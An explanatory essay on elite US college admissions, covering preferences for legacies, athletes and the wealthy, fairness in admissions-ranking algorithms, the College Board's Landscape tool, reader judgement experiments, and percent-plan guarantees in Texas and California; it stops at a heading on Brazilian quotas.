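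They also recount that in the early twentieth century, after test scores had come to favour Jewish applicants, a few elite private colleges began asking for essays and activities and used this material to favour the Protestant families they had traditionally served. Colleges now defend the same material as a way to look beyond test scores at an applicant's circumstances. Holistic review allows both uses because it leaves so much to the admissions reader's judgement.

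### What a place is worth

Who gets into Ivy-Plus colleges matters more if attending one improves students' careers. These colleges select people who would probably have done well anywhere, so comparing their graduates with other people cannot show whether attending helped. Chetty and colleagues therefore compared applicants who were admitted from waiting lists with those who were not. The Ivy-Plus colleges in their data put about 10% of applicants on a waiting list and later admitted about 3% of those. Colleges often choose from the list to fill a particular gap, such as a missing oboist or too few students from one region. If they choose this way, the two groups should have similar prospects.

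The researchers used other colleges' decisions to test whether a college admits the strongest applicants from its waiting list. If it did, other Ivy-Plus colleges should also prefer those applicants, since the colleges usually agree about who is strong. Applicants admitted by one college in the normal rounds have about a 50% chance of admission to another, while those rejected outright have less than a 10% chance. But the waitlisted applicants a college admitted did no better at other colleges than those it passed over, and other colleges rated the two groups the same. The test would fail if colleges valued different talents that each led to success, such as mathematical talent at one and artistic talent at another. The researchers could not rule this out completely, but the qualities they could observe counted in the same direction at each college.

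Legacies and children of the top 1% were more likely to get a place from the waiting list, so selection from it was not quite random. Excluding both groups and athletes barely changed the results.

Few of the applicants were old enough for the researchers to observe their earnings at 33, so the researchers mostly predicted those earnings from where applicants worked or studied at 25. Many applicants who missed out at one Ivy-Plus college attended another, so the raw difference between the groups understates the effect of attending one. The researchers adjusted for this and compared attending an Ivy-Plus college with attending an average flagship (a state's leading public university). In the published version, attending an Ivy-Plus college raises the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%, nearly doubles the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost triples the chance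 of working at a prestigious firm. The working paper put the earnings effect at 60%. It also reported that attendance at an elite graduate school rises from 6.2% to 11.7%, and work at a prestigious firm from 8.0% to 24.5%.

The last result needs some care because the researchers define a prestigious firm as one that employs unusually many Ivy-Plus graduates for what it pays, so we would expect attending an Ivy-Plus college to help people get into these firms. To limit the problem, the researchers ignore graduates of a person's own college when they classify firms. They also compared their list with outside rankings, and five of the ten largest law firms on it are in a published top ten. The finding is best read as evidence that Ivy-Plus graduates end up at the same employers, and that admission causes much of this.

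Attending an elite college hardly changes students' average earnings. Dale and Krueger (2002) found this by comparing students who got into similar colleges but chose different ones, and Chetty and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the method. Slow Boring's *Harvard will never be an engine of social mobility* draws on the earlier work to argue that rich students gain little from elite colleges because their families already have the contacts. Chetty and colleagues reply that the gains are at the very top of the income scale, where an average hides them, and that they are similar for rich and poor students when the alternative is the same flagship university. In practice, poorer students gain more because their alternatives are usually weaker. Still, the researchers accept that colleges with less than 1% of all students cannot do much for social mobility in general, and the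 Slow Boring title is hard to dispute.

### Whether the advantages predict success

An Ivy-Plus college could defend all of this by arguing that rich applicants are more qualified than others with the same test scores, in ways the scores miss, and that the gap is therefore not unequal treatment. Chetty and colleagues tested this argument by asking whether the favoured qualities predict later success.

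Researchers estimated how each applicant would have done at an average Ivy-Plus college, since legacies and athletes attend better colleges partly because of admissions preferences. They did this by adjusting each person's actual outcome for the effect of the college attended, and they included everyone whom a college admitted or waitlisted. Applicants with a lower academic rating and no legacy status, athletic recruitment or high non-academic rating had an estimated 11.4% chance of reaching the top 1% of earners. A high academic rating added 3.6 percentage points. Non-academic ratings and athletic recruitment made no clear difference, and legacy status reduced the chance by 1.1 points. Results for elite graduate schools and prestigious firms were similar, except that athletes did substantially worse than others. SAT and ACT scores predicted success well, even among applicants with the same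 high school grades.

This removes the most obvious defence of the three preferences, that they select students who go on to be more successful. A college may still want a good rowing team or a lively campus for its own sake, and Chetty and colleagues decline to say what colleges ought to value. Their measures of success, such as top earnings and employment at a prestigious firm, are also narrow. A non-academic rating might predict who becomes a good teacher or runs a charity, which those measures could miss.

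Graduates from rich families earn more than their classmates, but the researchers attribute this at least partly to career choice. These graduates more often go into finance, consulting and technology and less often into health, education or government. They are no more likely than poorer classmates to attend an elite graduate school or work at a prestigious firm.

### What would change without the preferences

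Chetty and colleagues simulated an Ivy-Plus class without the advantages from legacy preference, higher non-academic ratings and athletic recruitment. Ending legacy preference frees 112 places, which the simulation fills from the waiting list and the rejected legacies, according to each person's chance of admission without the preference. The share of the class from the top 1% of families by income falls from 15.8% to 13.7%, or by about 35 students. Other rich applicants take some of the freed places. Also removing the advantage from higher non-academic ratings lowers the share to 11.1%, and then recruiting athletes whose family incomes match those of other students lowers it to 9.9%.

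Altogether, the share of students from outside the richest 5% of families rises by 8.8 percentage points, or about 145 students per class. The researchers estimate that a college would lose about as many Black and Hispanic students if it ended race-based preferences and changed nothing else. The class does as well after graduation as the current one, or slightly better. Colleges could achieve the same mix of family incomes by giving preference to lower-income applicants with high academic ratings.

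The simulation assumes that nobody behaves differently under the new rules, which is hard to believe. Families who now pay for fencing lessons could pay for more test preparation, and private schools would adapt their advice. It also assumes that an Ivy-Plus education would be worth as much with fewer rich classmates, although contacts with those classmates may be part of its value. The researchers acknowledge both assumptions and present the results as a guide to the possible size of the change.

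The records are also old, covering people who started college between 2010 and 2015, before the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions and the recent decline in legacy preference. Chetty and colleagues found that the balance between top 1% and middle-class students at these colleges had barely moved in 20 years, despite many efforts to change it. Nobody has repeated the analysis on classes admitted under the new rules.

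Another objection is that removing the preferences would help less than people expect. City Journal's *Class at the Ivy League* points out that richer children tend to have better grades and test scores, so any system that selects on academic record will favour them. About 42% of Ivy-Plus students come from the richest 5% of families, and about a third still would after all three changes. Chetty and colleagues similarly find that the top 1% would still have 7.2% of the places if family income made no difference to who applied, got in or enrolled at a given score. That calculation treats equal scores as equivalent, although one applicant's 1510 may reflect more tutoring than another's.

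## Should an admissions algorithm know an applicant's background?

If one applicant's 1510 on the SAT reflects more tutoring than another's, an admissions model could allow for the difference, but only if it has data on their backgrounds. Many people would rather withhold that data so that the model cannot use it. Several economists and computer scientists instead argue for giving the model all the data and then deciding separately how much to help disadvantaged applicants. Their case rests partly on the factual claim that equal scores can predict different results for students from different backgrounds.

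### How colleges build a ranking model

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, distinguish two programs that people tend to treat as one. The trainer searches past records for patterns that predict an outcome, and it produces the screener, which scores new applicants. To build a screener, a college collects records of past applicants. Staff choose the outcome to predict and the information the trainer may use, such as test scores, courses and essay ratings. The trainer works out how much weight to give each item, and staff test the result on records they held back. They also set a cutoff, for instance by reading the top fifth of applications first.

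Staff make nearly all the choices that could favour one group, and the choice of which outcome the model predicts may matter most. A model that predicts past admission decisions copies the preferences of the people who made them, so it would favour legacies and applicants with high non-academic ratings at most Ivy-Plus colleges. A model that predicts first-year grades would favour legacies only if they earned better grades, but it would also favour students whose high schools had covered the first-year syllabus. A model that predicts graduation would favour applicants with more family money, because some students leave when they can't pay.

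The University of Texas at Austin used a model called GRADE to rank applicants for graduate study. Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) report in *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* that reviewers spent most of their time on the uncertain cases and merely checked applicants with very high or low scores. The university dropped GRADE in 2020, after critics objected that it relied on past decisions and on how elite an applicant's undergraduate college was.

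Colleges also have no outcomes for the people they rejected. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and illustrate it with a manager who hires women only if they interviewed badly. A model trained on those hires will underrate women, because the interviews are missing from its data. In admissions, the error can be in the opposite direction. If readers admit poor applicants only when a letter is exceptional, and the data leave out the letters, the poor students on record will be unusually strong and the model will overrate other poor applicants with the same scores.

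### Prediction and preference

Leaving applicants' background out of an algorithm's data can hurt the applicants a college hopes to protect. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers who write weaker letters for students of one race. Those students earn better college grades than their letters suggest, but an algorithm trained without data on race cannot detect this, so it repeats the teachers' bias. With the data, it can correct for the weaker letters. The same reasoning would apply to letters from a counsellor at a crowded school who has time to write only a few lines about each student.

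Test scores may work the same way. Suppose that at one college, students who scored 1250 on the SAT earn an average grade of 3.3 out of 4 if their school offered few advanced courses, and 3.1 if their school coached them for the test. Equal numbers come from each kind of school, so a model without data on schools predicts 3.2 for both. Suppose also that every 10 points on the SAT adds 0.01 to the predicted grade, and that the college admits anyone with a prediction of at least 3.25.

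| Applicant's school | SAT | Prediction without school data | Prediction with school data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few advanced courses | 1250 | 3.20 | 3.30 |
| Test coaching | 1250 | 3.20 | 3.10 |
| Test coaching | 1310 | 3.26 | 3.16 |

The blind model admits only the applicant with 1310, while the model with school data admits only the applicant from the school with few advanced courses, who will probably earn a grade 0.14 higher.

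If the two schools' averages were swapped, a 1250 from the school with few advanced courses would predict 3.1. The blind model would still predict 3.2, which is 0.1 too high for the disadvantaged applicant. It would therefore give that applicant a preference that nobody chose or measured, and adding school data would lower the prediction.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, argue that a college should use the data even then. They model a policymaker who makes the selection herself and wants both good outcomes and a more equal distribution of places. She builds the prediction from every characteristic that improves it, including background, and pursues equality only by setting a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group. In the example, she could admit disadvantaged applicants with a prediction of 3.05 or more and keep the cutoff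 at 3.25 for everyone else. The model still ranks applicants within each group as accurately as it can, and the college can see roughly how much the preference lowers grades.

Rambachan and colleagues extend the result to biased outcomes. An employer who thinks that performance reviews underrate a group can keep the model and lower that group's cutoff. This works well if the reviews underrate everyone in the group by a similar amount. If they mainly underrate people with a particular accent, a single lower cutoff cannot fix the ranking within the group, and the employer has to know about the problem to correct it.

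The argument also assumes that the policymaker may set different cutoffs for different groups. American colleges cannot do so by race, but class has no such protection. If the policymaker can only regulate how others select, Rambachan and colleagues would let firms use any predictive characteristic, provided that they disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. That result assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics are equally productive on average whatever their group, which does not hold for the two kinds of school above.

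When colleges must use a single cutoff and their past evaluations were biased, removing some inputs may be better. Isley, Gaebler and Goel cite theoretical work to this effect in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, but they also show that leaving out a sensitive attribute is not enough to remove the bias. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and raised the men's scores and lowered the women's. They then left out gender and trained models on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text. The embeddings still revealed gender almost perfectly, and when the artificial bias reached 2.5 points each way, admitting the top 20% meant admitting almost no women. Class is harder to infer from an application than gender, but essays alone partly reveal family income, so a model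 could pick up bias against poorer applicants in the same way.

### Whether equal scores predict equal grades

In the worked example, students from the two schools who had the same score differed by 0.2 grade points. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) found no such gap between richer and poorer students at elite American colleges, where test scores do not underpredict the college performance of less advantaged students. Grades at these colleges therefore don't support the popular argument that a poor student's score conceals greater ability. Data on background would add little to a prediction from test scores, so a college that favours the poorer of two applicants with equal scores has to defend the choice as a preference.

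The same study strongly supports keeping the scores. Friedman and colleagues report that students who scored 1600 on the SAT earned first-year grades 0.43 points higher than those who scored 1200. High school grades were much weaker predictors. Students with a 4.0 in high school did less than 0.1 points better than those with a 3.2, according to a summary by the Overdeck Family Foundation, an education funder.

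These results may not apply elsewhere. Elaine Allensworth, a University of Chicago researcher, told The Brown Daily Herald that her 2020 study found high school grades to be stronger and more consistent predictors of college graduation than ACT scores (*SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools*, 2024). Her study covered high school students in general, before any college had selected them. It also measured a different outcome, graduation, which requires passing courses for four years and may depend more on the habits that earn good high school grades. Friedman and colleagues could observe grades only for students whom these colleges had admitted, so the selective labels problem applies to their comparison too.

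British evidence is mixed. In 2014 the Higher Education Funding Council for England compared students who had entered university with the same school-leaving grades. Those from state schools tended to get better degrees than those from fee-paying schools, but those from disadvantaged neighbourhoods tended to get worse degrees than those from advantaged ones. Claire Crawford's research for the Institute for Fiscal Studies the same year also found that poorer students were more likely to drop out and less likely to get a good degree than richer students on the same course with similar school results.

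An accurate model of British degree results would therefore raise an applicant's predicted result for attending a state school and lower it for living in a poor neighbourhood, and many applicants do both. Poorer students may do worse for reasons that arise at university, such as long hours of paid work. The model cannot separate those reasons from ability, because it predicts results under current conditions and has no information on how a student would do with a larger grant from the university.

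### Missing test scores and noisy records

Even if groups have the same average ability, and a college corrects for every bias in their records, it may still know less about one group than the other. Garg, Li and Monachou (2021), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, built a model of this problem. Every applicant has a hidden skill, and both groups have the same distribution of it. Grades, letters and test scores each equal that skill plus random noise, and the noise is greater for disadvantaged applicants, perhaps because the college has never heard of their schools. The college knows all this and makes the best possible estimate:

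estimate = average + w × (record − average)

The weight w is close to 1 for a reliable record and close to 0 for a noisy one. Suppose skill has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that w is 0.8 for better-off applicants and 0.5 for disadvantaged ones. If one applicant from each group has a record of 2, the better-off applicant gets an estimate of 1.6 and the disadvantaged applicant gets 1.0. With a cutoff of 1.3, the college admits only the better-off applicant. It will admit about 7% of the better-off group and 3% of the disadvantaged group, although the two groups are equally able.

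Here the college's knowledge of background counts against a disadvantaged applicant with an excellent record. But withholding it would not solve the problem. In a simulation by Garg and colleagues, policies that ignored group membership generally did worst on both average skill and diversity. A lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group would admit more of its members, but the college would still need better information, such as test scores, to tell which of them are the most able.

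A college that requires the test, though, loses applicants who never take it. Garg and colleagues prove that when everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average skill of the students admitted from each group, but can either raise or lower diversity. When some applicants can't take the test, dropping it improves diversity only if the share of disadvantaged applicants who can take it is below a threshold, which depends on how much the rest of the application reveals about their skill.

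They illustrated this with records of students who applied to the University of Texas at Austin from 1992 to 1997 and enrolled. They treated students from the less privileged half of high schools as disadvantaged and assumed that a third of them could not take the test. The simulated college chose students for a selective programme. Later college grades served as the measure of skill.

| Information besides the test | Average grade, with test | Average grade, without | Disadvantaged share, with test | Disadvantaged share, without |
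|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class rank and field of study | 3.25 | 3.23 | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| The same plus first-year college grades | 3.49 | 3.51 | 25.0% | 30.9% |

Dropping the test helped on both measures when the college had first-year grades, but colleges don't have those grades when a 17-year-old applies. In the top row, which is closer to ordinary admissions, dropping the test cut the disadvantaged share by two-thirds. Real colleges also have letters and essays, which would make the drop smaller. Every student in the data had taken a test and been admitted, so the missing third is an assumption.

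Many colleges have made the test optional instead, which leaves applicants to judge whether a score will help them. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, found that high-achieving applicants to Dartmouth College from less advantaged backgrounds often withheld scores that would have helped them. Reporting their scores raised their chance of admission from 2.9% to 10.2%, and raised that of high-achieving first-generation applicants by a factor of 2.4. Dartmouth's admissions readers consider scores in the context of an applicant's background, so a score that looks ordinary for Dartmouth can be impressive for the applicant's high school. Applicants who withheld such scores had presumably compared themselves with the typical Dartmouth student.

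### How much a ranking depends on chance

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of removing applicants' backgrounds from a model built on real applications. Their data were 59,833 applications submitted over four years to a highly selective, engineering-focused American university. They trained the model on the first three years to predict who got in, then used it to rank the 15,540 applicants from the fourth. They treated the top fifth as the pool that staff would read first, and used fee waivers to identify low-income applicants.

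| Data given to the model | Low-income share of top fifth | First-generation share of top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 31% | 27% |
| Everything except race | 26% | 26% |
| Nothing about race, sex, family, citizenship or school type | 16% | 11% |

About 32% of all applicants were low-income. The full model came close to statistical parity on income, while the most restricted model roughly halved the low-income share of the top fifth. Applicants whom the university had admitted or waitlisted made up a little under half of the top fifth under both models, so the restricted model was no better at identifying them. It raised the average test score in the top fifth by the equivalent of about 10 SAT points.

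That result is weaker evidence for including background than it seems, because the model was predicting admission decisions. The university's staff had apparently given some credit for disadvantage, and the full model reproduced that preference. Rambachan and colleagues want to avoid this mixture because nobody can tell how much of an applicant's rank is a forecast and how much is the staff's preference. When Lee and colleagues changed the outcome to "admitted or waitlisted", the full model put fewer low-income and first-generation applicants in the top fifth.

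Their results for individual applicants are more troubling. They trained the same model 1,000 times, each time on a random sample drawn from the same past records, and counted how often each applicant landed in the top fifth. If a models put the applicant in and b leave them out, out of m in total, then the chance that two randomly chosen models agree is

consistency = 1 − 2ab / (m(m − 1))

Lee and colleagues counted applicants as consistent if they scored at least 0.95, which is the score of an applicant whom 975 of the 1,000 models place in the top fifth. They found that 9% of applicants were consistently in the top fifth and 60% were consistently outside it. The remaining 31% moved in and out of the top fifth depending on the sample. Since the top fifth holds 20% of applicants, more than half the places in any one ranking went to people whom another equally good model might have left out.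 When the models had no data on race, 5% of applicants were consistently in the top fifth.

A model's ranking of applicants can vary with the past records used to train it. A college that trains one model and keeps it will never see this variation, because that model gives the same answer every time. Averaging many models would make the ranking more stable, but applicants near the cutoff would still be almost tied. For them, the chance selection of training records may matter as much as anything the college decides about background. The harm is limited because the ranking only sets the order in which files are read, and people still make the decisions. An applicant loses out only if the class fills up before a reader reaches the file, which Lee and colleagues consider likely but could not measure.

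### Bonuses and quotas in Chile

Chilean universities admit most students by formula, which makes the downsides of a preference easier to estimate. Each degree programme publishes the weights it gives to high school grades and national tests, and applicants with the highest totals get in. In *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection*, Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues (2020) studied a sought-after engineering degree, using scores for about 3,500 people who listed it among their choices in 2017 and first-year grades for about 3,000 students admitted from 2010 to 2014.

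They compared three ways a university could admit more disadvantaged applicants: change the weights for everyone, add bonus points to disadvantaged applicants' totals, or reserve a share of places for them. They proved that for every bonus there is a quota that selects the same people. Both methods take the best scorers within each group, and a 30-point bonus with a cutoff of 730 is the same as a cutoff of 700 for the disadvantaged group. The political argument over quotas and bonuses is therefore partly about appearances, although the two can select different people if the applicant pool changes after the university has set its numbers. In that case, a quota keeps the share of places fixed, while a bonus keeps the point advantage fixed.

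Bonus points worked better than new weights for income and school type. The best bonuses were 30 points for applicants with below-median incomes and 35 for those from public schools, when the top applicant had about 833 points and the last one admitted had 722 to 733. These bonuses nearly eliminated the difference in selection rates, with little loss in predicted first-year grades.

The estimate of a small loss assumes that a poorer student with 700 points will do as well as a richer one with 700, because Mathioudakis and colleagues predicted grades from scores alone. If that is roughly true in Chile, as it is at the Ivy-Plus colleges, the estimate is about right. If poorer students do worse at equal scores, as Crawford found in Britain, the true loss is larger. The university had probably admitted few students with scores as low as the bonuses would allow, so the estimate for them also extrapolates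 beyond most of the data.

### Who pays for a group quota

A bonus or quota has to define the group it helps, and some disadvantaged applicants will fall outside the definition. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) develops the two-region model of admissions to show what happens to these applicants under a racial quota. American colleges may not use racial quotas, but Brazilian universities have used them.

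The model has four assumptions. There are fewer minority applicants than other applicants, and a larger share of them come from the poor region. Within a region, race makes no difference to academic preparation. Applicants from the rich region are more likely to reach any given score. The selective college has fewer places than applicants, while another college takes everyone.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and applicants from rich regions are twice as likely as those from poor regions to reach any score near the cutoff. The table compares a single cutoff for everyone, a quota that reserves 30 places for minority applicants and sets one cutoff for each racial group, and a rule that admits the top 10% of applicants from each region regardless of race.

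| Applicants | Number | Single cutoff | Racial quota | Top 10% of each region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, poor region | 150 | 9 | 18 | 15 |
| Minority, rich region | 50 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Majority, poor region | 200 | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| Majority, rich region | 600 | 73 | 60 | 60 |

Under the quota, majority applicants from the poor region lose places even though their schools are the same as those of minority applicants there. They also need a higher score than minority applicants from the rich region. Tang and colleagues prove that the second result must occur unless, at some score,

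rich region's share reaching it ÷ poor region's share reaching it ≥ η / (1 + (1 − η) × M/N)

M and N are the numbers of minority and majority applicants, and η is the quota divided by the number of places minority applicants would get if places were allocated in proportion to applicant numbers. Here η is 30/20, or 1.5. The right-hand side is then 1.71, the minority selection rate of 15% divided by the majority rate of 8.75%.

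Tang and colleagues draw a paradox from this inequality. A wide gap between the regions makes the harm easier to avoid, so as that old injustice fades, the quota becomes more likely to create a new one. The paradox is weaker than it sounds, because satisfying the inequality isn't enough to avoid the harm. The regional ratio in the table is 2, which satisfies it, yet poor majority applicants still face the higher bar. This always happens when each racial group has a single cutoff and the quota at least matches the minority's share of applicants. Under such a quota, poor majority applicants avoid the higher bar only if the college also spreads each group's places across the regions, for example by admitting 8.75% of majority applicants from each.

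The finding about who loses places is more robust, and it gives a reason to include an applicant's region among the inputs. Admitting the top 10% of each region raises minority admissions from 15 to 20 without taking a place from anyone in the poor region. It helps minority applicants less than the quota does, and leaves those in the rich region slightly worse off than a single cutoff would. This outcome is fair only if race makes no difference within a region. Tang and colleagues deliberately leave out discrimination inside schools. The regional rule would give no credit to a minority student in the rich region whose teachers steered her away from advanced courses.

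## What happens when colleges give weight to disadvantage?

Few American colleges use fixed rules such as a regional quota or a 30-point bonus. Most rely on admissions readers, who can credit an applicant for doing well at a poor school only if they know the school is poor. Many readers review more than 100 applications a week in the busy season, and some of the schools are unfamiliar to them. In 2015 the College Board began work on a tool to give readers information about applicants' schools.

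### The rise and fall of Landscape

*Educational Context Matters* (Howell, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2022) gives the College Board's own account of the tool it built for colleges. The colleges that the College Board surveyed lacked basic information about the high schools of roughly a quarter of their applicants. To make the tool usable in every state, including those that banned racial preferences, the College Board left race out of the data.

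The first version was called the Environmental Context Dashboard. The College Board dates it to 2016, while Georgetown University describes a first release to ten colleges in 2017. The dashboard showed an applicant's SAT score beside the range of scores at their high school. It also rated the school and the neighbourhood on measures such as crime, housing and family income, and averaged the two ratings into one number from 1 to 100, labelled the "Overall Adversity Index".

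In May 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the College Board would expand the scheme. According to UPI (2019), 50 colleges, including Yale, had tested the dashboard, and 150 would use it that autumn. Two applicants from the same street and the same school had the same number on the index, and the College Board never altered anyone's SAT score. But the press called the index an "adversity score", and many people thought it rated the individual student or adjusted their SAT result. *Counselors Blast College Board's Plan to Assign Students a 'Disadvantage' Score* (Gewertz, 2019) describes college counsellors' objections. According to the Education Writers Association's *College Board Explains 'Environmental Context Dashboard'*, some critics complained that the index ignored race, while opponents of racial preferences suspected it was a way around state bans.

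The College Board withdrew the index that August and renamed the tool Landscape. Its chief executive, David Coleman, told the Associated Press that the single number had been a mistake. Times Higher Education reports that Landscape had two scales from 1 to 100, one for the school and one for the neighbourhood. Each scale averaged six indicators: predicted college attendance, household structure, median family income, housing stability, adults' education and crime. The College Board also let students see the information about their own school and neighbourhood, which probably mattered more than splitting the number, since any reader could average the two scales.

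The neighbourhood scale tracked family income closely on average but, like any area measure, was inaccurate for some individuals. Howell and colleagues found that nearly 85% of SAT takers from the most disadvantaged tenth of neighbourhoods had family incomes below $65,300, compared with about 10% in the least disadvantaged tenth.

More than 200 colleges and scholarship organisations used Landscape by 2022, and many colleges turned to it after the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023. In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi warned colleges against "unlawful proxies" for race, including geography, according to Insight Into Academia's *College Board Ends Admissions Tool Amid Federal Pressure*. The College Board ended Landscape that September, citing changing federal and state policy on demographic and geographic information in *An Update on Landscape*. Edward Blum, whose group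 Students for Fair Admissions won the Supreme Court case, praised the decision in The EDU Ledger's *College Board Ends Tool That Helped Colleges Find Disadvantaged Students*. Julie Park, an education professor, argued that the decision undermined efforts to admit more low-income students, according to University of Maryland College of Education's *Op-Ed*.

### More offers but no more students

The main evaluation of Landscape is *Can Standardizing Applicant High School and Neighborhood Information Help to Diversify Selective Colleges?* (Mabel, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2022). It covers more than 3.7 million applicants to 43 colleges and compares the three admission cycles before each college adopted the tool with the first cycle of use. In their Brookings summary, *Can better information on applicants’ backgrounds increase socioeconomic diversity at selective colleges?*, the team reports that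 applicants from the most disadvantaged schools and neighbourhoods were five percentage points more likely to get in than similar applicants the year before. That is a 25% increase, from roughly 20 in 100 to 25 in 100. The overall mix of admitted students changed much less, because few applicants came from such places.

Enrolment did not change overall. If 8 of the original 20 had enrolled, 8 of the 25 would have enrolled with Landscape. Some of the extra students may have had better offers elsewhere, and others may not have been able to afford to come. Money seems to be at least part of the reason. At nine of the 43 colleges, applicants from the most disadvantaged places became 4 to 10 percentage points more likely to enrol, and most of those nine had used Landscape to help decide scholarships. But the researchers picked out the nine by their results, and these colleges may differ from the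 other 34 in other ways.

All four authors work or used to work for the College Board. They state that it had no editorial control and that they gained nothing financially from the tool's use, and a finding of flat enrolment does little to promote the tool. I worry more about which colleges took part. A college that volunteers to use the tool has probably already decided to admit more disadvantaged applicants, and it might have admitted some of them without it.

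### Re-reading real applications

An experiment can separate the effect of the information from the effect of the college's intentions. In *Admitting Students in Context*, Bastedo, Bell and colleagues, three of whom worked for the College Board, asked admissions officers at eight selective universities to re-read more than 18,000 borderline applications from earlier years. Each officer received a random mix of files with and without the dashboard, and the researchers compared the new recommendations with the original decisions.

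The officers favoured disadvantaged applicants more than the original readers had, whether or not they could see the dashboard. Each ten-point rise on the disadvantage scale multiplied an applicant's odds of admission by about 1.06 in the original decisions, 1.12 in the re-reading without the dashboard and 1.09 in the re-reading with it. Chance could easily explain the difference between the last two figures. Bastedo and colleagues think a short briefing before the experiment, which stressed the importance of context, prompted officers to look harder at what was already in the file, such as essays, letters and the name of the school.

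The dashboard itself helped in a narrower set of cases. When an applicant came from a high school that sent the university few applicants, officers who saw the dashboard gave more credit for outscoring classmates. Each extra 100 SAT points above the school's stronger students was worth about two percentage points. It made no such difference for schools the officers already knew. The dashboard also seemed to help disadvantaged applicants at the universities with the most holistic review, but that result was only marginally significant.

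The officers in the experiment didn't have to find financial aid for the students they recommended, so they may have been more generous than they would be in a real admissions cycle. Still, the results suggest that a college can achieve a good deal by telling its admissions readers to consider context. Many apparently don't already. Bastedo and colleagues cite a survey in which 95% of admissions officers said they used holistic review, but only 29% read applications in light of the opportunities in the applicant's family, neighbourhood and school.

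### Choosing a policy and choosing a person

Readers may also support a preference for disadvantaged applicants in principle and then fail to apply it. Munguia Gomez (2023), in *Fairness and Merit in the Selection of Advantaged and Disadvantaged Applicants*, surveyed 190 people at a national admissions conference. Some chose between two applicants who differed only in SAT score and household income, while others chose between two policies that would typically admit those same applicants. Of those choosing between applicants, 70% picked the richer one with the higher score, but only 37% of those choosing between policies picked the one that favoured such applicants.

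Each participant then made the other choice with the same information, and 40% switched sides. Munguia Gomez suggests that people apply different standards of fairness to the two choices. When choosing a person, they consider what that person has earned, but when choosing a policy, they think more about how places are shared out overall. In a later experiment, telling some participants that their institution prioritized a fair overall distribution cut the gap by about half.

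Two lines in a table give much less information than a real application, and a reader with an essay and three letters might behave differently. But the gap appeared across 16 experiments with 8,653 participants. A college could therefore announce a preference for disadvantaged applicants, employ readers who sincerely agree with it, and still admit a class much like earlier ones.

Readers also seem more willing to raise an applicant's rating for disadvantage than to lower it for advantage. Munguia Gomez, Levine and Phillips, in *How information about college applicants’ socioeconomic context shapes their evaluation*, ran a series of experiments in which people rated an applicant on academic record alone, then again after seeing a page modelled on Landscape. When the page described a poor school and neighbourhood, about 60% raised their rating. When it described a rich school and neighbourhood,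 43% lowered their rating and 38% left it unchanged.

The difference seems to come from beliefs about effort. Some people see advantage as a tailwind, which lets an applicant get the same score with less effort. Others see it as a good bicycle, which helps only those who pedal. In one experiment, 66% of participants who read the tailwind explanation lowered their opinion of a rich applicant's effort, compared with 44% of those who read neither explanation. Those who read neither, though, adjusted their admission ratings about equally for advantage and disadvantage, so the asymmetry does not appear every time.

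Munguia Gomez simulated what the asymmetry could do to a class. In the simulation, 55% of applicants had family incomes below $80,000.

| How readers treat income | Share of admitted students with incomes below $80,000 |
|---|---|
| They look only at SAT scores | 27% |
| They raise poorer applicants and lower all richer ones | 59% |
| They raise poorer applicants but lower only 54% of richer ones | 41% |

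The last row probably overstates the problem, because the simulation raises every poorer applicant while only about 60% of the participants did so. A fairer comparison would have shown a smaller difference between the second and third rows.

### Guaranteed places in Texas and California

Some states guarantee admission based on class rank instead of relying on a reader's judgement. Since 1998, Texas has guaranteed a place at its public universities to students in the top 10% of their high school class, although the University of Texas at Austin now sets a stricter cutoff. Students at poor schools compete for the guarantee only with their classmates, so using class rank takes their school's circumstances into account.

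The guarantee on its own has had mixed effects on enrolment, according to Duffy (2025), in *Admissions Redesigns*. Researchers who compared students just above and just below the cutoff in one large urban district found that it raised enrolment at the state's flagships, mostly among students from high schools that already sent many people to college. Cortes and Lincove (2018), in *Match or Mismatch?*, found that certainty of admission led well-prepared low-income students to aim for more demanding universities, but did not have this effect on less prepared ones. Duffy reports that the guarantee made high-achieving low-income students 24 percentage points more likely to apply to a university that matched their record, compared with 15 points for richer students.

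As with Landscape, financial aid made a large difference. Duffy describes an experiment in which the University of Texas at Austin promised free tuition and help with housing to low-income students near the top of their class, while a comparison group got a letter encouraging them to apply. Among students in the top 6%, who already had guaranteed admission, 43% of those promised aid enrolled, compared with 24% of those sent the letter.

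*Winners and Losers?* (Black, Denning and Rothstein, 2020) used Texas records to study students who gained or lost access to the state's flagship university at Austin. Those who gained access became more likely to attend college and to graduate, and there was some evidence that they earned more several years later. Those who lost access were no less likely to attend college or graduate, and did not earn less, presumably because most of them had other good options. These findings do not support the long-standing worry among critics of such plans that students admitted this way will struggle and that those who lose places will suffer.

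The evidence from California is even more favourable. From 2001 to 2011, the University of California gave a large admissions advantage to the top 4% of each high school. *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity* (Bleemer, 2021) compared applicants just above and just below that cutoff. At the least advantaged schools, those who enrolled at a selective campus had SAT scores around the 12th percentile of their new classmates. Attending nonetheless raised their chance of graduating within five years by about 30 percentage points, and their early-career earnings by up to $25,000 a year. These estimates cover only students whose choice of university changed because of the policy, and they are imprecise because that group is small. Even so, they would have to be very wrong for the policy to have harmed the students it admitted.

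### Quotas in Brazil

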